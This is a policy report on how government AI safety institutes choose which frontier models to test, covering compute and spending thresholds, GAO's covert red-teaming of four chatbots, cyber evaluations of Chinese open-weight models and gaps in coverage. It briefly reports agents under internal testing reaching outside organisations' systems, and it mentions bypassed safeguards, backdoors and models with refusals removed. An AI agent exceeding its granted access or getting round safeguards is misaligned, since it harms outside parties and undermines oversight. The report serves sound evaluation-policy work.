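Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover the companies that build frontier models rather than individual models or uses. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.) They suggest using a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, to decide whether the law covers it. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. They point out that American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

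A trigger based on the developer would have covered o1-mini because OpenAI made it, regardless of how much compute went into it. It could also cover work unrelated to a finished product, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for insiders who sabotage safety systems. It therefore suits internal deployment better than a rule that applies only once a model reaches the market.

A spending threshold for companies is also easier to apply than a compute threshold for models. With a model threshold, regulators have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute used to train an older model that helped design the new one. A company's total spending includes all of this, so regulators don't have to assign compute to particular models. They would still need to define AI spending, for example by deciding whether it includes free computing that a cloud company gives a developer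 in return for shares.

State laws that use company size have mostly combined it with a compute threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

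New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. It also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test.

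In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counted three states with frontier-safety laws (ARI 2026). The third is probably Illinois, with SB 315. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that if states count compute differently, one state's law may cover a model that another's leaves out.

Requiring both a compute threshold and a company size threshold excludes small companies, but it still misses capable models below the compute threshold. A company with billions in revenue can release a small, capable model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP without publishing the report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to use company size to solve this problem.

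Revenue is also a worse measure than spending. A new company might raise several billion dollars, train a powerful model and have no customers yet. A spending trigger would include it, but a revenue trigger would not until the year after its sales reached the threshold. Revenue is easier to verify from a company's accounts, which may explain why legislators chose it.

A spending trigger is most likely to miss models from small teams that distil a large company's model or remove the safeguards from an open-weight one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the compute used for fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of that used for pre-training. These teams may never spend enough to meet the trigger. A large company would find the trigger hard to avoid, because it would have to stop spending, and splitting itself up would not work when affiliates are counted together.

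A company's size is a poor guide to which of its models need testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their trigger for regulation, where a duty can apply to everything a company does. An institute that can run eleven full tests a year could test about two models from each of five companies, or one from each of ten, but it would still have to choose which models to test.

### Use

In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, used surveys and web-traffic data to pick four widely used American platforms for an audit that Senator Maggie Hassan had requested: Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk (2026). For an October 2024 report, GAO had selected companies by the generative AI they were known to have built and the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. The 2026 selection did not depend on such commitments.

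GAO didn't need the developers' permission either, because its investigators tested the products covertly in spring 2026, using accounts that any customer could have opened. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario of a mass-casualty attack and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours and obtained information that experts judged largely viable. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO acknowledged that many of the details were already online but said AI had done in hours what could have taken weeks or months.

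The results are better evidence about the safeguards of popular products than about the danger of any one model. GAO tested each platform only once, and it agreed with Anthropic that this was too few tests for statistical significance and did not support comparisons. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports another objection from Anthropic, that GAO had no baseline and so could not measure how much the tools added to what a person could do without them. All four companies said their products had improved since the tests, which took place about six months before GAO published the report on 18 November. OpenAI reran the requests that led to three responses falling short of its policies, and its newer GPT-6 Astra refused them.

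The choice of data also affects the list. Web traffic records visits to a chatbot's own site, so it misses people who use a model through another company's app or run an open-weight model on their own computer. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a separate study in which CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots. The ten included Meta AI, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot and Snapchat's My AI, all absent from GAO's list. The researchers found that eight of the ten would help plan violence. A cut-off after the fourth most popular product therefore excludes products with similar problems.

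Heim and Koessler rejected use as an early filter because it seems impossible to measure before release, though this objection is weaker for an established product. When OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT, it already knows roughly how many people will use it on the first day. An institute can rank the product by its existing audience and test the new model before the switch. This method fails for a new product, or for an open-weight release that unexpectedly becomes popular.

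The EU's reach criterion applies a similar idea to businesses, with a threshold of 10,000 registered business users. It would identify a model that many firms depend on even if few consumers have heard of it. Neither this count nor web traffic would have identified Claude Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected users.

A developer has little reason to turn customers away to avoid meeting a use criterion, since its income comes from them. It could still keep its official customer count down by splitting customers among several products or selling through resellers.

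### Which criteria work together

The table rates each criterion on the same points.

| Criterion | Can an institute measure it before release? | Dangerous models it tends to miss | Harmless models it tends to catch | How easily can a developer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, often before training starts | Small models that are distilled, highly efficient or able to reason at length; narrow biological models | Older or inefficient large models, in growing numbers | Increasingly easily, by distilling or by moving compute to the time of use |
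| Capability | Only with access to a nearly finished model or the developer's results | Models whose skills a light test fails to bring out | Few, mainly through cheating or leaked questions | Fairly easily if the developer runs the tests, less so if the tasks are secret |
| Company size | Yes, from accounts or spending | Models from small teams; with a revenue test, also those from rich start-ups | Many, since it covers everything a large company makes | With difficulty |
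| Use | Yes for an established product, no for a new one | Restricted models and privately run open-weight models | Popular models with modest skills | With difficulty, short of losing customers |

How an institute joins two criteria matters as much as which ones it picks. Suppose that each of two criteria misses 20% of dangerous models, and that their mistakes are independent. If a model has to meet both, as in the Californian law, the combined miss rate is

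1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

If meeting either criterion is enough to trigger testing, the chance of missing a model that needs it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Requiring both makes sense for a law that imposes costs on companies, because it exempts more harmless models. Accepting either is better for a quick first check, since a false alarm leads only to a few days of automated testing.

Company spending and training compute are the best pair of measures for deciding whose models to look at, with a developer included if it exceeds the limit on either one. The spending limit covers small models from large developers, which a compute limit misses. A newcomer that puts most of its money into one very large training run may stay under the yearly spending limit but would exceed the compute limit. Both figures exist before release, and the institute doesn't need to have the model to use them.

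They produce a list that is too long for full tests, so capability has to shorten it. The institute would run light tests on each significant model from these developers, including models that only their own staff use, and reserve its experts for models that score high or show a sudden gain. This reduces the circularity of having to know that a model is dangerous before deciding to test it. The institute would still need access to the models, which voluntary agreements do not guarantee.

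How widely a model is used is a better guide to how to test it than to whether it has dangerous skills. A widely used product with modest capabilities needs frequent checks of its safeguards, which GAO showed an outside body can make without an agreement. A highly capable model with 50 approved customers needs a deep capability test and close attention to who has access. Heim and Koessler suggested combining compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, and with user numbers to identify the most widely used. These combinations still make sense, but company spending should now be used alongside compute in both.

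In practice, mistakes are correlated, so the real miss rate would be higher than 4%. For example, a small team that distils a strong model from a rival's outputs may stay below any compute or spending limit and have no users until the day it publishes the weights. An institute could find that model only by scanning new releases and testing the promising ones, by which time anyone could have a copy.

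## Which developers and models go untested

As of early December 2026, only three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are publicly known to have given a government institute a model to test before general release. The British and American institutes have also tested Chinese models after release, mostly from three companies. There is no public sign that a government has tested models from most other developers, including Meta. Models that never leave the company, are altered after release, or do one narrow job also tend to go untested, whoever makes them.

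### Coverage in early December 2026

Each cell gives the closest scrutiny that the government body is known to have given any of the developer's models, with an example. "Legal duties only" means that the EU AI Act applies to the developer's models on the EU market but the AI Office has announced no test. An asterisk marks a developer that has an access agreement with the institute, so an unannounced test may well have taken place.

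| Developer | UK AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Before release: GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Before release: o1, 2024 | Legal duties only |
| Anthropic (US) | Before release: Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Before release: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Legal duties only |
| Google DeepMind (UK and US) | Before release: Gemini 4 Argon, under way in October 2026 | No known test* | Legal duties only |
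| Microsoft (US) | No known test* | No known test* | Legal duties only |
| xAI (US) | No known test | No known test* | Legal duties only |
| Meta (US) | No known test | No known test | Legal duties only |
| Amazon (US) | No known test | No known test | Legal duties only |
| Nvidia (US) | No known test | No known test | Legal duties only |
| Mistral (France) | No known test | No known test | Legal duties only |
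| DeepSeek (China) | After release: V4 Pro, 2026 | After release: V4 Pro, 2026 | Legal duties only |
| Moonshot AI (China) | After release: Kimi K3, 2026 | After release: Kimi K3, 2026 | Legal duties only |
| Z.ai (China) | After release: GLM-5.2, 2026 | After release: GLM-5.2, 2026 | Legal duties only |
| Alibaba (China) | No known test | After release: a Qwen model, as a comparison, 2025 | Legal duties only |
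| Xiaomi (China) | No known test | No known test | Legal duties only |
| Rakuten (Japan) | No known test | No known test | Legal duties only |

A cell that reads "before release" doesn't mean the developer's next model will also be tested before release, as the case of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 showed. "No known test" is even weaker evidence, because UK AISI has named only a few of the systems it has studied and CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of particular models. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped, according to the Associated Press.

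CAISI's reports on Chinese models contain some indirect evidence about its testing of American ones. To judge DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the same tasks on American models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. In the GLM-5.2 report, it tested the capabilities of those three using versions with the developers' outer safety filters switched off. It is unclear from the reports whether CAISI received these versions before launch. A chart in the DeepSeek report uses results from 35 models, most of which CAISI has probably never written up separately.

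Meta is the largest gap in testing among American developers. It released its Muse Wonder models in October 2026 and assessed them itself for cyber misuse, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the models would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards in place, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. That rating depends on how well the safeguards work. UK AISI's red team exists to check claims of this sort, but no government body is known to have checked this one.

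### Testing open-weight models without consent

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how an institute tests a model whose weights are public. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers instead of using a service run by Z.ai or another company. This also kept its private test questions from Z.ai. A badly configured server can make a model look weaker than it is, so CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores.

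An institute that waits to download a model's public weights can test it only once everyone else has access too. If tests find a problem after launch, the developer of a closed model can still watch for misuse, repair its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), an open release gives up those options permanently. Testers can still warn the people who defend networks and tell buyers what they found.

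Moonshot has twice planned a short gap between launching a model on its own service and releasing the weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. It launched the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and scheduled the weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). An institute can test the model as a customer during those 11 or 12 days, which is about as long as UK AISI's light tests take, including checks and reporting. If the result were alarming, the institute could ask the company to hold back the weights, but the company could refuse.

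Publishing a model's weights does not mean everyone can run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its Hugging Face page. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes about 20 of them just to hold the weights. A criminal gang could rent the chips or pay a hosting company, but a lone novice probably could not run the full model at home. UK AISI's accessibility criterion should therefore rank a very large open-weight model somewhat below an equally capable small one, although no one can control either once the weights are public.

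### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, GLM and earlier Kimi models

CAISI began its work on Chinese models with DeepSeek in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of security weaknesses and censorship. That November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, again after release, on cyber, software, science and mathematics benchmarks. It also compared the model's "CCP alignment score" with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and a Qwen model from Alibaba.

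The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, has the clearest design. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose them in advance, so it could not pick the tests that made the model look bad. The model was unlikely to have seen the answers to two of the benchmarks in training, because they were not public.

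CAISI then combined the scores with a method from educational testing, called item response theory, in which models play the part of students and tasks the part of exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the difficulty of the task and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, and CAISI reports the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. On that scale a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

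DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. The estimates differed because they used different tests. On public benchmarks the model was close to the leaders, scoring 97% on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's private software test it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. This supports outside testing of any developer, because a company that chooses its own benchmarks will tend to choose flattering ones.

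CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score of 32% from only some of the tasks. It weighted the five fields equally, so a model could be dangerous at hacking and still get a mediocre overall score. None of the nine benchmarks measured help with chemical or biological weapons.

CAISI tested safeguards in more depth in its GLM-5.2 assessment. It gave the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and the model refused most of them. The model never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working exploits but had no malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI rated its cyber skill level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

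The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it later. Officials had reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing assessments, so either the halt took effect slowly or officials allowed reports on Chinese models. If they allowed them, the public now learns more about CAISI's tests of foreign models than of American ones.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

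The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and four days before its weights were due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model must build the most powerful attack it can, earning credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the leading models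 reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test was The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

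Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate between about 0.3% and 45%, but it shows that a model whose weights were days from publication could do the task. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been only the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Kimi K3's success came about three months later.

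The institutes called the assessment preliminary, with good reason. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they could run only some of their cyber tests, so the model's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' ratings. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately left open for the attacker. The joint page also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's earlier report gives 21.4%, and the page does not explain the change. The difference is small compared with the gap to the leading models, but an outsider cannot tell which figure to use. UK AISI said it would test Kimi K3 again after the weights came out, but no result appears to be public.

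### How far open-weight models lag in cyber tasks

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. In its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

To get the new figure, UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. It tested them on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also tested them on The Last Ones, a simulated network, with ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. It then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven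 months earlier, on the simulated network. The institute trusts the short tasks more because there are many more of them.

Differences in price make the lag matter more. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who can keep trying could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although DeepSeek did not get as far on this network.

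Fewer months of lag do not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. If task length doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a doubling time d of eight months, UK AISI's estimate at the end of 2025, a lag of six to ten months means a skill gap of 1.7 to 2.4 times. If progress has since sped up so that d is four months, a lag of four to seven months means a gap of 2 to 3.4 times. Open models would then be fewer months behind, but the skill gap would be wider. Defenders care mostly about the lag in months, because it measures the time they have to prepare.

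The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If they did so on the same schedule, a downloadable model with Mythos Preview's skills would arrive between August and November 2026.

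Two later results suggest the gap may have closed further, though neither is a government test. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra, then less than two months old, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models on a set of benchmarks. But the index measures general ability, and CAISI's experience with DeepSeek is a reason to doubt that public benchmarks capture the gap. In November, the Israeli security firm A Security compared two Chinese open-weight models with five closed ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws that the firm had planted in web applications, more than any other model in the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm tested no Anthropic model, and the closed models named in the article, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were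 not the strongest available. Finding planted flaws with the help of the firm's software is also easier than taking over a browser.

Judging by the public record, Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably the untested model that most needs testing. Its files were on Hugging Face by 4 November, within the period when, taking UK AISI's estimate at face value, models with Mythos Preview's skills would be publicly available. Neither institute appears to have published a test of it. The July result for Kimi K3 is a poor substitute, because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further and reports large gains in security work.

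### Models used only inside the developer

Models that companies use only internally get the least outside scrutiny, partly because a model with only a few thousand employees as users ranks very low on UK AISI's accessibility criterion. CAISI has tested some unreleased models but has not named them. Companies can argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers these models.

There are reasonable arguments for not testing models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders have no access to these models, so they cannot misuse them. The company records what its staff do with a model, can switch it off in minutes, and has more to lose than anyone from an accident on its own network. An institute that can run perhaps a dozen full tests a year does more good by testing models that millions of people are about to use.

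Those reasons apply to misuse much better than to loss of control. In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents undergoing internal tests had reached systems belonging to other organisations. In August, a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) about such incidents at Meta called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. The risk of an agent acting on its own grows with the number of tasks it carries out, whoever sets them. Suppose a developer with no customers runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, and one in a million ends in action against an outside system. It should expect about three such events a month.

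An institute that watched 1,000 runs in a conventional pre-deployment test would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing behaviour this rare. Its time is better spent checking whether the company's monitors would notice the behaviour, which UK AISI's red team has begun to do with frontier companies. CNA reported that the signatories of the White House accord have also promised to announce, by the end of December, controls meant to stop models reaching systems "in unexpected ways".

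Outsiders know even less about internal use in China. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The labs' technical papers describe agents exploiting network access that their test environments already allowed, and in some cases crashing internal systems, but none describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. American companies disclosed their incidents voluntarily, so the lack of Chinese disclosures is weak evidence that nothing similar has happened in China.

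### Modified versions of open-weight models

No institute routinely tests the versions that other people make from an open-weight model. CAISI noted in its GLM-5.2 report that it had not tested any version with the built-in refusals removed, and it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Most modified versions do not need a test of their own. Removing a model's refusals does not make it more skilled, so a capability test that gets past the original's refusals covers the modified versions fairly well. Refusals were little obstacle in cyber tests, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse exploit work and UK AISI tried again when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused. In biology, however, GLM-5.2 refused some of the sensitive questions. CAISI's biology benchmark also measured how readily and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers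 were right, so its report does not show what a version without refusals knows.

Testing the original model is also not enough when a modification makes it much more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a modified version of Kimi K3, and three months of further work took it from well behind the leaders to the top of a general ranking. Moonshot had the money, the staff and the original training data. A small group with a few rented chips could not match that gain in every subject, but it might in one narrow subject. An institute could reasonably ignore the thousands of light modifications and retest only when a well-funded developer announces a large gain over a model already on the list.

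It can be hard to tell which model another was built on. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* recounts that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by a government programme, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3 when people inspected its configuration files. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Checking the files would tell an institute in an afternoon whether its results for the parent model are likely to apply to the new one. CAISI also has reason to check because it searches for backdoors, and a hidden behaviour in the parent could survive in models presented as another country's.

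### Specialised biological models

Models that design proteins or analyse genetic sequences fall outside the EU's systemic-risk class and the NSA's cyber threshold, and UK AISI is unlikely to select them because it looks for the best general-purpose systems. No public record shows that any of the three bodies has tested a named biological model before its release. UK AISI has researched filtering the training data of protein models as a safeguard, which suggests that it has the expertise to run such tests.

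Specialized AI tools may be a concern because they can do things in their own field that chatbots cannot, and because many come from universities and small companies that publish the weights. These developers seldom have a security team or any contact with an institute.

The argument for tolerating the gap is that specialised biological tools are hard to use well. Their designs are of little use without a trained biologist and a working laboratory. A chatbot that explains methods in plain language and corrects mistakes probably helps a novice more, and the institutes already test chatbots for that. This argument is weaker now that agents can run scientific software for a user, which lowers the expertise needed. The institutes could cover part of the risk by giving a general model access to the best public biological tools during its test. UK AISI's list of triggers, which includes new tools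 and new software connections, already points towards this. It is not known whether the institutes do it.

### Smaller and non-American developers

CAISI tests American companies' models because those companies have agreements with it, and it tests Chinese models because the Commerce Department told it to examine adversary countries' systems. French, Japanese and Singaporean developers are in neither group. UK AISI has no such restriction, but it picks open-weight models that might lead the field, and few European or Japanese models qualify. That leaves the AI Office to test Mistral, and it has not yet announced a test of any developer. Among Chinese developers, institutes focus on a few. Franzen lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the models that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook, so it was near the top of the open-weight field, but no institute is known to have tested it.

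Testing only the top-ranked model assumes that the runners-up are weaker at everything, but a model that ranks third overall could be the best at hacking. Frequent releases also make it hard for the institutes to test every model. Homeland Security Newswire names five Chinese labs that publish capable models every few months. If each does so every four months, that is 15 models a year, more than the 11 full tests that UK AISI might manage in a year for the whole world.

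Still, the evidence that Chinese models lag is a decent reason not to fully test them all. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put them behind American ones, as Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, which argues that Americans overrate the threat. A model that is several months behind has skills that institutes have already measured in an older closed model. It could still surprise them, but a few days of automated tests on each new open-weight model would catch most surprises. These tests require no agreement or travel, only servers and a standing instruction to run them. Closed models from smaller companies are harder to test because an institute can reach them only as a paying customer, with the safeguards in place.

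### Fields outside national security

UK AISI and CAISI focus on security risks, and the EU leaves routine testing to the developers. So nobody in government tests, before release, whether a new model gives dangerous medical advice, treats loan applicants unfairly or responds harmfully to a user in distress.

Ordinary reliability failures affect far more people day to day than a model's skill at breaking into networks does, but testing for them rarely requires a government laboratory. A university, consumer group or sector regulator can open an account, test the product that customers use and publish the results, without secret tasks or an unfiltered version of the model. These failures also show up in use, and the developer can correct them, at least in a closed model. The institutes have skills, secure premises and access that nobody else has, so it makes sense for them to focus on tests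 that others can't do. In the United States, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI, according to NIST. That could bring ordinary reliability into government testing, though only for models that the government wants to buy.

Persuasion fits this division badly. Its harms may be diffuse and hard to notice in use, and customers may never see the most persuasive version of a model. UK AISI kept human influence in its mandate and published a large experimental study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. The study covers persuasion in general, and no published test measures how persuasive a particular new model was before its release.

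## Rules proposed for choosing what to test

Some reformers want to change the rule institutes use to pick models, and others want to change who applies it. Either change is worth making only if someone acts on the test results, since finding a dangerous model does little good by itself.

### Whether companies act on test results

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers then looked for a public response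 to each of these 211 findings.

Of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said explicitly that the finding had prompted it. The researchers also found that 40 of the 211 findings had influenced policy, but only one had led to binding action.

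The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies do nothing, because a company can fix a flaw quietly or announce the fix without crediting whoever found it. The study is most likely to miss fixes prompted by pre-deployment tests, because UK AISI reports to developers privately before a launch. The researchers claim only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. They want formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The simplest, a duty to answer each serious finding in writing, could be added to an access agreement without a new law.

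### Ranking six models with invented numbers

An institute can compare possible tests with a rough score:

score = chance that the test changes a decision × harm weight

The decision may be the developer's, such as whether to delay a launch, or someone else's, such as whether a hospital should patch its network after a warning. The harm weight is a judgement, on a scale up to 10, of how much damage the wrong decision could do. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the tests are much shorter than a full test, to keep the sums simple.

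| Model | Chance of changing a decision | Harm weight | Score | Evaluator-weeks | Score per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: leading closed model | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 | 6 | 0.50 |
| B: minor update to A | 0.05 | 8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.20 |
| C: open-weight model near the frontier | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| D: mid-size developer's model | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.08 |
| E: model used only inside its developer | 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 | 6 | 0.45 |
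| F: open biological model | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.40 |

Suppose the institute has 12 evaluator-weeks. If its access agreements cover only A, B and D, it can test all three, for a total score of 3.7. It spends a third of its time on D, which adds very little to the score, because it has no access to a better option. If it also downloads models with public weights, its best choice is A, B and C, for a total of 5.0. If it can require access to any model, it should test A and E, for 5.7.

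In this example, the institute gains more from testing public weights, which requires no permission, than from the legal power to require access. That power is worth more to a larger institute. With 24 evaluator-weeks, it raises the best total from 6.5 to 8.9. An institute limited to A, B and D would still score 3.7 with 24 weeks, because it would run out of models to test.

The best choice also depends on the guesses. Each row below changes the guesses for one model and assumes 12 weeks and the power to require access.

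| Changed guess | Best set | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| None | A, E | 5.7 |
| C has a 0.3 chance of changing a decision | A, B, C | 5.8 |
| B turns out to be a major update, with a 0.2 chance | A, B, C | 6.2 |
| E has a harm weight of 6, because outsiders cannot misuse it | A, B, C | 5.0 |
| F has a 0.3 chance and a harm weight of 10 | A, B, F | 6.4 |
| A takes eight weeks to test | B, C, E | 4.7 |

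The leading closed model belongs in nearly every set, which supports UK AISI's habit of starting there. The rest of the ranking depends on numbers that nobody knows well. In the last row, A still has the highest score of any model, but testing it takes so much time that a set of three other tests scores 0.1 higher than the best set that includes A. If an institute published its guesses, outsiders could argue about the ones that matter, such as the harm weight of a model with no outside users.

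The Belfer figures bear on the first column of numbers. The chance that a test changes a decision is

p = f × r

where f is the chance that the test finds a serious problem and r is the chance that somebody then acts on it. If r were only 14%, the share of significant findings with a documented response, p could not exceed 0.14 for any model. If r is equally low for every model, all the scores fall and the ranking stays the same. It is probably lower for models with public weights, because the developer cannot recall them and only defenders can act. If that halved the chances for C and F, an institute without legal power would still do best to test A, B and C, but the total would fall from 5.0 to 4.2. The power to require access would then add more than testing public weights does.

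The score leaves out two benefits of testing. Testing a harmless model gives evaluators a baseline for the next one, and expecting a test may make a developer more careful.

### Tiers, triggers and random draws

A fixed-tier system sorts developers or models into classes in advance and gives each class a set amount of scrutiny. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. The bill's duties, which include independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

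Tiers are predictable, so a company can budget for them, and officials have little room for favouritism. But they allocate testers' time clumsily. If one large company made A, B and E in the example, testing every model from top-tier companies would take 14 weeks. Testers would spend two of those weeks on a minor update and none on C or F.

A capability trigger bases the decision to test on measured gains in a model's capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access for a new risk assessment. If the measurements are accurate, a capability trigger would select a major update for testing, whereas a tier based on the developer would treat every update alike. Someone still has to decide what counts as a large gain, and the developer sees the scores first.

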